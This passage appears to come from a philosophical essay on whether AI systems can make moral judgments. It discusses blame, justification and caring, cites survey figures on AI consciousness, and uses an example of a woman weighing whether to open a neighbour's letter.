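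Holding someone to a reason also involves blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots that must make moral distinctions will sometimes make mistakes, so they should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A machine that changed its conduct in response to blame would have part of what makes people answerable. But Freire and colleagues observe that people's moral decisions affect their own lives in a way that a language model's do not. Maya may lose Tom's friendship over the letter, but a chatbot that gave her bad advice has no comparable relationship to lose.

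This answer identifies a difference between a bare classifier and an inarticulate person, though it doesn't show that everyone who judges must be able to justify the verdict. After her stroke, Churchland's aunt Betty could not have defended her views, but she still seemed to know what was fair. Justification may therefore be part of how people normally acquire and correct moral judgment without being required for each judgment.

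### Caring

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgments as the point where thought becomes practical. Many philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has at least some motivation to avoid it. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) find it plausible that robots will lack capacities that human moral decisions depend on, such as empathy. Freire and colleagues conclude that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models lack it.

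Caring can mean that a verdict guides what the system does, so that it leaves Tom's messages alone even when reading them would be quicker. Researchers can test for this as they would any other behaviour, and learning from examples does not rule it out.

Caring can also mean feeling something, which probably requires consciousness. In a 2020 survey that Freire and colleagues cite, about 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82% rejected or leaned against it. AI researchers in a later survey gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

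People can apparently make moral judgments without caring much about them. Hills discusses the philosopher Robert Howell's concern that someone who learns from another person that helping the needy is right may feel no motivation to help. She replies that someone who "just sees" that it is right may not care much either. Purves and his colleagues treat psychopaths as unable to appreciate moral reasons, but acknowledge that the evidence also fits the view that psychopaths recognise moral facts and are unmoved by them. If that view is correct, an unfeeling machine could also make moral judgments, though few people would call the machine good.

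Concern for Tom might help Maya notice the newspapers on his doormat, but the imagined system can already detect them. Concern would also affect what she did after reaching a verdict. She might keep wondering whether she had been right to open the letter, look for signs that she had misjudged the danger, and apologise to Tom when he came home. A system could give equally good advice about the letter without doing any of this.
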